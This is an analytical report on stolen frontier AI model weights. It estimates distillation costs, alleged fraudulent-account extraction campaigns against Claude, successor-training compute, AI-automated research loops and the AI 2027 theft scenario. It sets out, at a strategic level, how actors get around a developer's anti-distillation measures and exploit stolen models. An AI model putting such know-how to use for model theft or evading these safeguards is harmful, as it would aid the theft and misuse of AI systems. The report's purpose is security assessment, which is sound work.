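A thief short of chips might prefer a model that needs less computing power to run. Distillation can provide one by training a smaller model to imitate the stolen one. The American company Thinking Machines reportedly did something similar with open weights. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites the South China Morning Post's claim that the company used Kimi K2.5, among others, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

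Suppose the teacher is a model like Mistral Large 4 and generates 100 billion tokens. At 400 tokens per second for each H100, that takes 69,000 chip-hours. If the student is an existing open-weight model with a tenth of the teacher's active parameters, training it on those tokens takes 3.1 × 10²¹ operations, or about 2,200 chip-hours, so generating the tokens uses nearly all the compute. The whole job would take the small actor a month, the middle one 14 hours and the large one less than two hours.

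If the same chips can run ten times as many copies of a student that size, the small actor soon makes up for the month spent training it. After *t* days, the actor would have done 10 × (*t* − 30) days' worth of work with the student, compared with *t* days' worth with the original, and the two are equal at about 33 days. Training a smaller student is the only kind of further training that directly makes up for missing chips.

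A smaller model distilled from a stolen one tends to keep the stolen model's ability on common, easy tasks and lose it on long or unusual ones. Hard tasks are the reason to steal a frontier model, since a thief with easy tasks could use a small open-weight model without stealing or distilling anything. I expect distillation to help a small actor most when it has one narrow kind of task that is too hard for any small public model, and plenty of examples of that task for the stolen model to work through.

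| Further training | H100 chip-hours | Small (100) | Middle (5,000) | Large (50,000 free) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning, fifty attempts | 1,100 | Half a day | Under an hour | Under an hour |
| Smaller student, 100 billion teacher tokens | 72,000 | A month | 14 hours | Under two hours |
| Training on the scale of Composer 2 | 6–25 million | 7–29 years | 2–7 months | 5–21 days |
| Training on the scale of Composer 2.5, lower estimate | 12–47 million | 13–54 years | 3–13 months | 10–39 days |

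### Distillation without theft

A paying customer can train another model on a model's replies without having its weights, and American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Ground News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Labs Used 24,000 Fake Accounts to Copy Claude* attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

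In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by actors based mainly in China (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day over the 45 days, no more than a busy programmer might need.

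The fullest government account followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) covers company by company. The agencies said that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. They also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, though SecureWorld notes that this was an inference and that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

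The next day, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation "baseless and without legal basis", described distillation as common practice worldwide, and said American companies' own reports show that they "extensively distill Chinese models". These quotations come from the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, added that the agencies had given no evidence.

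The ministry denied wrongdoing, but it did not say that the six companies had never trained on American models' answers. The Inkling case suggests that the ministry's point about American companies is at least partly right. However, Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for others to use, while Anthropic bars the companies it accused from using Claude.

### What holding the weights adds

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes that someone with a model's weights can run it without restrictions, modify it and study it, while someone with access to an interface gets only its answers. For distillation, the difference is that someone with the weights controls the teacher model.

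A developer can limit the number of requests, close accounts and block whole organisations, and according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has done the last two. Anthropic has also made its models summarise their reasoning before they reply, because the full reasoning is the most useful thing for a student model to copy. The American agencies recommended quietly giving worse answers to suspicious accounts. A company that distils through an interface can therefore never be sure that it is learning from the real model. Someone running stolen weights has none of these problems and can read the full reasoning.

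The weights also supply full output probabilities. Before it writes a token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has well over a hundred thousand entries, and then picks one. An interface normally returns the pick, sometimes with the probabilities of a few runners-up. If *p* is the teacher's probability for each token and *q* the student's, a student that sees only the chosen token *x* trains to reduce

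−log *q*(*x*)

whereas a student that sees everything trains to reduce

−Σ *p*(*i*) log *q*(*i*)

summed over every token *i* in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "begin" 60%, "start" 30% and other words the rest. One sampled answer teaches the student a single word, and the full probabilities teach it the whole preference at once. Averaged over enough samples, the two methods push the student towards the same place. The advantage is that the student needs fewer teacher tokens, which matters to a thief who has to generate them. The thief can also have the teacher score text that the student wrote, and reading takes less compute than writing.

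Using Kimi's open weights, Cursor's engineers added small extra layers that guess several tokens ahead to make the model run faster. They trained these layers to match the main model's exact probabilities, which they found sped up the training. A customer of a closed model could not have done this.

In exchange, the thief has to run the model on its own chips, whereas a company that distils through an interface uses the developer's. If each of Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million exchanges produced 3,500 tokens, which is my assumption, they came to about 100 billion tokens, the same as in the student example. Generating them would have kept about 64 H100s busy for the 45 days. That is a small number for Alibaba but nearly two-thirds of what the small actor owns.

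The cost is small either way. At Mistral's price of $2.10 per million tokens written, 100 billion tokens cost $210,000, and 69,000 hours on rented H100s at the $2.50 assumed earlier cost about $170,000. Frontier developers usually charge more than Mistral, but the difference would hardly matter to a large company. An interface also gives access to each new model as it comes out, which stolen weights do not. According to the American agencies, MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

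A small actor that can get and keep accounts is better off training on outputs from the model's interface than on outputs from stolen weights, because this saves both the compute for inference and the trouble of a theft. Mid-sized and large actors can easily spare that compute, and for them the weights are the better source.

### How much distillation explains

Whether distillation accounts for a large part of Chinese progress is still disputed. The American agencies think it does, and argue that the $5.6 million widely quoted as the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 is misleading because it omits the cost of data taken from American models. Just Security says China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". China's foreign ministry attributes the progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026)).

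Some of the American case is weaker than it looks. SecureWorld lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly targeted to train V3 and R1, but all three came out after the original V3 and R1, so they can only have helped with later versions. The cost argument also needs care, because the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would cost only about $1,100 at 3,500 tokens each and Mistral's price. Even a thousand times that volume would add about a fifth to the $5.6 million. The figure's main omission is the research that went into the American models, and nobody has put a price on the part of it that a student model picks up from their answers.

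Token counts can also understate the effect of training text. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges with Claude come to about 12 billion tokens on the same assumption, less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion in Kimi K2's pre-training. Their contribution may be larger than that share suggests, because worked examples of reasoning come late in training, when a comparatively small amount of text can change how a model approaches a problem. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, the Kratsios memo claimed only that distilled models match the originals "on select benchmarks", which could reflect anything from real ability to skill at taking tests.

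Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion, saying of the Chinese that they "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Distillation alone probably does keep a student behind its teacher. But a company can distil first and then do its own reinforcement learning, and Composer 2 ended up well ahead of the model it started from. (Cursor has not disclosed all of its training data, so its gains may not be pure reinforcement learning either.)

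Training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, would largely settle how much distillation helps. The companies that could do it have no reason to publish the result, and I know of no independent estimate. If distillation is powerful, a stolen model that can be used as a teacher without limits is very valuable to anyone with the chips to train a student. Anthropic has argued on similar grounds for keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. But a company that has already spent two years training on Claude's and GPT's answers has had much of that benefit, and would gain less from using the stolen model as a teacher than from running it.

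## Judging whether the thief can build the next model

A thief can improve a stolen model with further training, but the victim still has the research programme that produced it and will eventually build a better one. The thief will then have to steal again or train a successor, which requires a new training run, many experiments and methods that the weights do not reveal.

### Where developers' chips go

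The final training run for a released model uses only a small part of the compute that a developer spends on research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies. For R&D compute spending, they used an earlier estimate for OpenAI and the figures that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) disclosed when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For each released model, they estimated the number of operations in the final training run and converted it into dollars using assumptions about the chips' efficiency and hourly price.

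| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax, so the pattern isn't limited to the richest developers. MiniMax's share is the least certain, partly because the training cost of one of its video models is very uncertain. Excluding the video models lowers the share to about 12%, but that figure still counts video research in MiniMax's R&D spending.

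Developers also use many of their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took about 60% of the total. OpenAI's share was probably similar. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025. OpenAI's total compute spending that year was probably about $17 billion, since Epoch AI describes its $50 billion commitment for 2026 as roughly triple the 2025 figure. If final training runs took the same share of OpenAI's R&D compute as in 2024, they would use only about 5% of all its compute.

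These estimates don't separate out the inference that developers use for research, such as when AI agents write the code for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on each input to AI research and found no data on how much inference research uses. That amount is the most important number for judging whether a thief could replace a research staff with copies of a stolen model.

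### What a successor would cost in chips

Suppose the final training run for a successor takes 10²⁶ operations, about one and a half times elie's estimate of what Cursor's budget could have pre-trained. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, the run takes about 71 million H100-hours. Companies pay for chips by the hour whether or not the chips are busy, so a share of spending is roughly a share of chip time. If the final run takes 22.6% of the total, as at MiniMax, the whole programme needs about 316 million hours, or about 744 million at OpenAI's 9.6%.

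| Work | Small (100) | Middle (5,000) | Large (50,000 free) | Large (all 500,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run only | 81 years | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| With experiments, at MiniMax's ratio | 360 years | 7 years | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| With experiments, at OpenAI's ratio | 850 years | 17 years | 20 months | 2 months |

The small actor can't build a successor. The middle one could finish the training run in 20 months only if it already knew exactly what to do and nothing went wrong. The large actor could probably build one, but the work might take most of two years using only the chips it has free. A government willing to divert every chip it controls could shorten that to a few months, so for a state the answer depends on how much other work it would give up. These times are optimistic. Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak, and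 at that rate each run would take between 1.1 and 2.7 times as long.

A thief might hope to skip the experiments by learning from the victim which ideas work. If that were easy, we would expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion from.

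Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the same problem for lawful competitors. A company with a tenth of a rival's compute can try to invent better methods, copy the rival's methods, or train on the rival's outputs. Copying is often quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would use that time to get further ahead. Epoch AI guesses that training on a rival's outputs shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it.

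Copying and distillation mainly help a company catch up, and a thief who has a model's weights has already caught up with that model. To get beyond it, the thief needs new ideas, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with little compute to find them faster than the leaders. The leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some methods, including the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), also save more compute in larger training runs, so a company limited to small runs gains less from them.

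### The stolen model as a researcher

A capable enough model might make up for the missing research staff by doing the research itself. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the growing use of AI in its own development could lead, "given enough compute", to a system that designs its successor without human help. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. For a thief, the loop would work like this:

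1. Copies of the stolen model propose changes to the training method and write the code to test them. This needs chips for inference.
2. Experiments, mostly small training runs, test the proposals. This needs more chips.
3. The thief adopts the changes that work, so that the same chips produce a better model. This step needs hardly any chips.
4. A new training run produces that better model, whose copies then make better proposals. This needs the most chips at one time.

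Cunningham and colleagues worked out when such a loop would speed itself up. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a method that halves the compute doubles the efficiency. The condition is

*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

where *s* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1% and the models' abilities stay the same. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy ideas first. The other two terms describe the loop through the model: *c* is the percentage gain in ability from 1% more efficiency, and *r* is the percentage rise in the rate of improvements from 1% more ability. If the sum is above 1, progress accelerates even when the developer adds no chips or staff. If it is below 1, the model still helps, but progress slows unless the developer keeps adding them.

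Cunningham and colleagues estimated where AI companies stand using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI ability that combines many benchmark scores. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to raise R&D productivity by at least 15% for the loop to sustain itself. Reported gains in engineers' productivity since coding agents appeared suggest that each point raises it by about 9%. The researchers call this a rough calculation, and they think the gain per point has risen lately, so the loop could become self-sustaining soon.

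A thief would probably gain less than the victim from each improvement in a model's ability. The value of *r* falls if copies of the model generate ideas faster than the available chips can test them, and a thief short of chips would reach that limit sooner. A developer also earns more revenue from better models and can spend it on chips to train still better ones. The thief lacks this feedback loop because a state under chip controls can't simply buy more chips, and a thief who keeps the theft secret can't earn much from the model.

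Research that takes little compute to check is an exception. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with this kind of research, and give more efficient inference as an example. A thief could have the stolen model improve the software that serves it, which would let each chip run more copies. Such gains tend to come in bursts and then level off, because software that already reaches half of a chip's potential can at most double in speed. Still, even the middle actor would have enough compute for this research, since it doesn't require training a new model.

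*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases, to distinguish a self-improvement loop that amplifies itself from one that dies out. In its model, a developer can cross the threshold between the two before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast even when the loop doesn't sustain itself. So if a thief's models improve quickly after a theft, an assessor can't conclude that the stolen model is responsible.

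### How much research AI was doing in 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published a first index of its own automation in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of it. Anthropic derived the figures from internal records such as Slack messages, and nobody outside the company has published a check of them.

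Research does not necessarily speed up in proportion to the share of tasks that AI leads. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its pace. In the spring, it had estimated that for AI to double overall progress by making staff more productive, the productivity boost would have to be about ten times what it was then seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes that estimate. If the boost was fourfold, the estimate implies that staff would need to become about forty times as productive, but Redwood Research guesses that five times would be enough.

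METR's newer estimate is higher than Anthropic's, though its range is wide enough to be consistent with Anthropic's finding. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace about 1.8-fold.

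METR also concluded that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A stolen model of this kind would be most useful to a thief who already employs many good researchers. The small actor, which employs none, would gain little until models can do all the work themselves.

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By the earlier estimates, the large actor could run 37,000 long agent sessions on its spare H100s, the middle one 3,700 and the small one 70. So a state with 50,000 spare chips could, on paper, match the number of agents on that platform. The comparison is loose, because Claude may be larger than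 Mistral Large 4 and some of Anthropic's agents are probably waiting for programs to finish.

But if the large actor ran 37,000 agents, it would have no free chips left for experiments. Anthropic's 2025 R&D budget would have been enough to rent about 187,000 H100s for the whole year at the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, nearly four times the large actor's free share. Developers have acquired more chips since then, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million.

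To see what that does to research, let *N* be the number of agents and *E* the number of chips that run experiments, and suppose that research output grows with

√(*N* × *E*)

An actor with a quarter of the victim's chips that divides them in the same way has a quarter of the agents and a quarter of the experiments, so it gets a quarter of the output. The same is true of any formula in which doubling both inputs doubles the output. The stolen model raises the output of both sides and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. (Cunningham and colleagues caution that nobody knows the true formula.)

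Diminishing returns would weaken this result. If the victim's extra agents mostly try the same ideas as the others, the victim wastes some of its advantage, and a thief with a quarter of the chips makes more than a quarter of the progress. Good human researchers could also help a thief choose its few experiments well. Both effects could narrow the gap, but they would be unlikely to put a thief with far fewer chips ahead.

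### The theft in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which China steals a leading American model and uses it for AI research. They drew on trend forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises, but the scenario is not evidence that events will go this way. It is useful because an assessor can compare its numbers for each step with the estimates above. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since said that 2027 was only the most likely single year for the most advanced systems to arrive, and that they expected them somewhat later.

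In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the world in AI. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, and its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. Chinese leaders expect to get only one chance to steal a model, so they discuss whether to take OpenBrain's current one, Agent-1, or wait for a better one. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. DeepCent then has to get Agent-2 running efficiently before it can help with research.

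In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent has tested, deployed and further trained the stolen model by August 2027. It can use almost all of China's compute, which is 10% of the world's, while OpenBrain alone has 20%. DeepCent is only two months behind but moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It has also obtained some of OpenBrain's methods, but has to train its own models from then on.

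The theft has cut DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two, but each month of lag now represents more research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI made algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would have been with human researchers alone, so a six-month lag equaled about nine months of human research. By the summer of 2027 the multiplier is between 10 and 25, so a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months. Measured in human research, DeepCent is further behind than before the theft, although it would be further behind still without the stolen model.

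Half the compute and half the pace fit the simple formula above, and both rest on the assumption that chips limit research. Kokotajlo and colleagues apply this assumption throughout their scenario. OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its next model, Agent-3, and 25% for experiments, so testing ideas takes about four times as much compute as running the agents that propose them. Earlier, 200,000 copies, equivalent by their count to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, had raised the pace of algorithmic progress only fourfold.

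If the large actor divided its free chips in the same proportion, it would have about 9,700 for agents and 40,300 for experiments. It could run about 7,200 long sessions, a quarter of the number on Anthropic's platform. The scenario gives the thief more chips than that. A tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted would be two million, or 40 times the large actor's free share. An assessor who finds the scenario plausible should still expect a real thief to do worse than DeepCent, unless the government lets it use nearly all of the country's chips.

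When readers asked why China steals only one model in the scenario, one of its authors replied that the choice had been a toss-up. The author reasoned that OpenBrain and the American government could quickly make another theft harder and slower, and that China was only two or three months behind, so a second theft would not have been worth the extra effort. The author also conceded that sabotage deserved more attention, since the team had assumed that each side's attempts would roughly cancel out.

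A researcher who commented on a draft thought a second theft was more likely, and guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of the later training stages of Agent-3 or Agent-4, and probably the full weights, partly because models were becoming smaller than the scenario assumes. Only three main models appear before OpenBrain's security becomes very good in December 2027, so one more theft would give China two of the three.

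The two views differ mainly over how hard a second theft would be. The value of a second theft also depends on how much compute the thief has. A thief that can't train successors to the stolen model has to keep stealing new ones, while a thief with nearly enough chips to keep up can train its own next model and has less reason to risk stealing again.

### Secrets compared with weights

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets as well as its weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assumes that a leak of secrets is 1 kilobyte, about a page of text, out of the most useful 10 kilobytes a company learned in the past month. It assumes that a theft of weights means copying about 2 terabytes a month. Dean describes the difference as around a million times, but 2 terabytes is two billion times as much as 1 kilobyte.

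Secrets are also harder to guard because they are in people's heads. Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had broad access to them in 2024 and expected about 2,000 through 2026. He therefore used separate security levels for weights and secrets. He thought a top-priority government effort could raise weights from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months, but that secrets would not reach SL5 until 2028. If he is right, a state could still learn how a developer made its next model after losing the chance to steal it.

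What secrets are worth depends on how many models the thief trains. If *T* is again the cost of a training run and *g* is the factor by which stolen secrets cut it, a thief who trains *n* models saves

*n* × *T* × (1 − 1/*g*)

Stolen weights save *T* only once. If the secrets halve the compute needed to train each model, they save as much as the weights after two models and more from the third onwards. They may save even more, because a thief who knows which ideas worked can skip some of the experiments that use most of the R&D compute. The savings shrink over time, though, because the victim keeps finding better methods.

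Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in pre-training methods cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A thief whose methods are a year out of date would need three times the compute to train the same model. For the large actor, that would turn a two-month training run into a six-month one, so the secrets of current methods would help about as much as 100,000 extra chips during the run.

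In another estimate from the same paper, the yearly gain is 2.5-fold for training runs at the frontier and 1.5-fold for small ones, so a middle actor that trains modest models would gain less from the same stolen secrets. Even if a successor took a third of the computing power to train, the small actor would still need 27 years. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American companies but fail to get Agent-2's weights, and the secrets are little use because Russia has no notable project of its own to build advanced AI.

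Stolen secrets would help an actor more than stolen weights if it had capable researchers and enough chips for repeated training runs, but its methods were well behind the frontier. Secrets have an even greater advantage if a good open-weight model is available, because the actor can use that model while it trains its own. A company like DeepSeek, whose methods are already close to the leaders', would gain less from secrets. Some secrets, such as the code Cursor wrote for Blackwell chips, depend on hardware, and a thief with older or Chinese-made chips might have to rework them.

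An actor with too few chips to train a model needs the weights, because secrets about training are useless to it. A secret method for faster inference would still help, provided the actor has a model to run. If the method doubled the number of tokens each chip generates per second, 100 H100s would do the work of 200.

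## Estimating how fast stolen weights lose value

A stolen model is usually worth less to the thief a year after the theft, even though it still gives the same answers. Open-weight models catch up with it, the victim releases better models, and training an equal model gets cheaper. An assessor should estimate these effects separately, because their importance depends on the thief. For example, the victim's newer models matter a great deal to a competitor but little to a group that wants to break into company networks.

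Open-weight models usually set the deadline, because a thief has little that others lack once anyone can download an equally capable model. Let *L* be the number of months between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it, and *d* the number of months the thief needs to get the stolen model running. A thief who copies the weights on release day then has

*L* − *d*

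useful months. During *d*, the thief adapts serving software to the model and, in a large organisation, takes chips off other work. One month is a reasonable starting value for *d*, and an unusual architecture could make it longer. A lag of four months then leaves three useful months.

### How far behind the open models are

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. The gap on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

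This test treats near ties as matches. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored on 18 November, so on the stricter test it was at least five months behind. Six months is the better figure for judging a theft, because the stolen model may still be stronger than an open model that nearly ties it.

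Other estimates run from three months to eight:

- CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier when it tested the model in April.
- AISI estimated four to seven months on cyber tasks in July, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on short tasks. On simulated networks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old, but AISI has fewer of these networks and considers that result weaker evidence.
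- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also from July, implies about six months overall and four on cyber.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated 4.4 months in September, using METR's data on the length of task that models can complete. At any one time, the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months on cyber in October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.
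- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

These figures don't clearly show whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's rose. Mozilla calculates that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla also says the gap resets with every release cycle.

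### Why matching scores can overstate the catch-up

Estimates differ most for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the American government and was testing a Chinese competitor, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

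In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 appears to have caught up with Mythos Preview on mathematics but not on programming or cyberattacks, so an assessor's conclusion depends heavily on the choice of test. On three sets of high-school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 96–99% and Mythos Preview 95–99.5%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, the scores were 21% and 57%.

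An old test can't distinguish two models that both score close to 100% on it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare models from different years using one fixed set of benchmarks.

Developers can also tune their models to public tests. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly for this reason. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also explains that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts, and a host that serves a model badly will lower its score. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that developers cannot train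 on most of the test, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports.

Distillation probably helps AI developers catch up faster, but it may help more in some areas than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's model lags so far behind on cyber attack.

A thief needs to know when an open model will match the one they have just stolen, and even an accurate measure of past lag doesn't show this. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind because its score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index matched GPT-5.4's. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 at the time, and the 3.4-month figure doesn't show how long open models will take to get from 51 to 60. After a large jump at the frontier, the wait can be much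 longer than the recent average. AISI warned that its own estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

For an ordinary frontier model, an assessor could use a central estimate of six months and a range of four to eight. For a model far ahead of other models in the ability the thief wants, eight months or more is a safer assumption.

### The victim releases better models

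According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April, or about one model every six weeks. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 about ten weeks apart. At these rates, a thief who needs a month to get a stolen flagship model running has two to six weeks to use it before the victim sells a better one.

Most new releases improve slightly on the previous one. GPT-5.5 scored only two points more than GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI needed eight and a half months to gain the eight points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A thief who is one release behind has lost little, but falls behind by about another point each month.

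The pace of new releases has not slowed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, and Anthropic says it writes up to 30% faster. A thief who sells access to an older model has to compete with better models that are also getting cheaper.

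New releases reduce the value of stolen weights most for thieves who want to be ahead of the victim or its customers, such as commercial rivals and state AI programmes. They matter less to a thief who wants a fixed job done, because a new release doesn't make that job harder unless the thief's opponents use it to defend themselves.

### Training an equal model gets cheaper

The third effect is on the cost of replacing the stolen model. If an equal model took *C₀* of compute to train at the time of the theft, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the cost is

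*C*(*t*) = *C₀* / *g*ᵗ

The value of *g* is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year, using data from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the training compute needed falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, which a factor of 6 can represent. It warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better training data may account for most of the progress.

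MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a capability level somebody else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 per year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The author fitted a line through the models that had reached each level with the least training compute, and counted improvements in the later stages of training as well as in pre-training.

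Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that 3 is too low for catching up. But a commenter on the LessWrong post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called its estimate too high. Newer models are more likely to have trained towards the benchmarks. They are also more likely to use long reasoning, which lets a developer train with less compute but makes each answer take more. A replacement that needs little compute to train but a lot to run is a poor one for a thief with few chips.

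The table applies the formula to the successor model considered earlier. At the time of the theft, that model's final training run would take the middle actor 20 months and the small actor 81 years. The last two columns show how long the actor would have to wait before it could train an equal model in a reasonable time, assuming it had the best methods available by then.

| Yearly factor | Cost left after 6 months | Cost left after 12 months | Wait until the middle actor could do it in 3 months | Wait until the small actor could do it in a year |
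|---|---|---|---|---|
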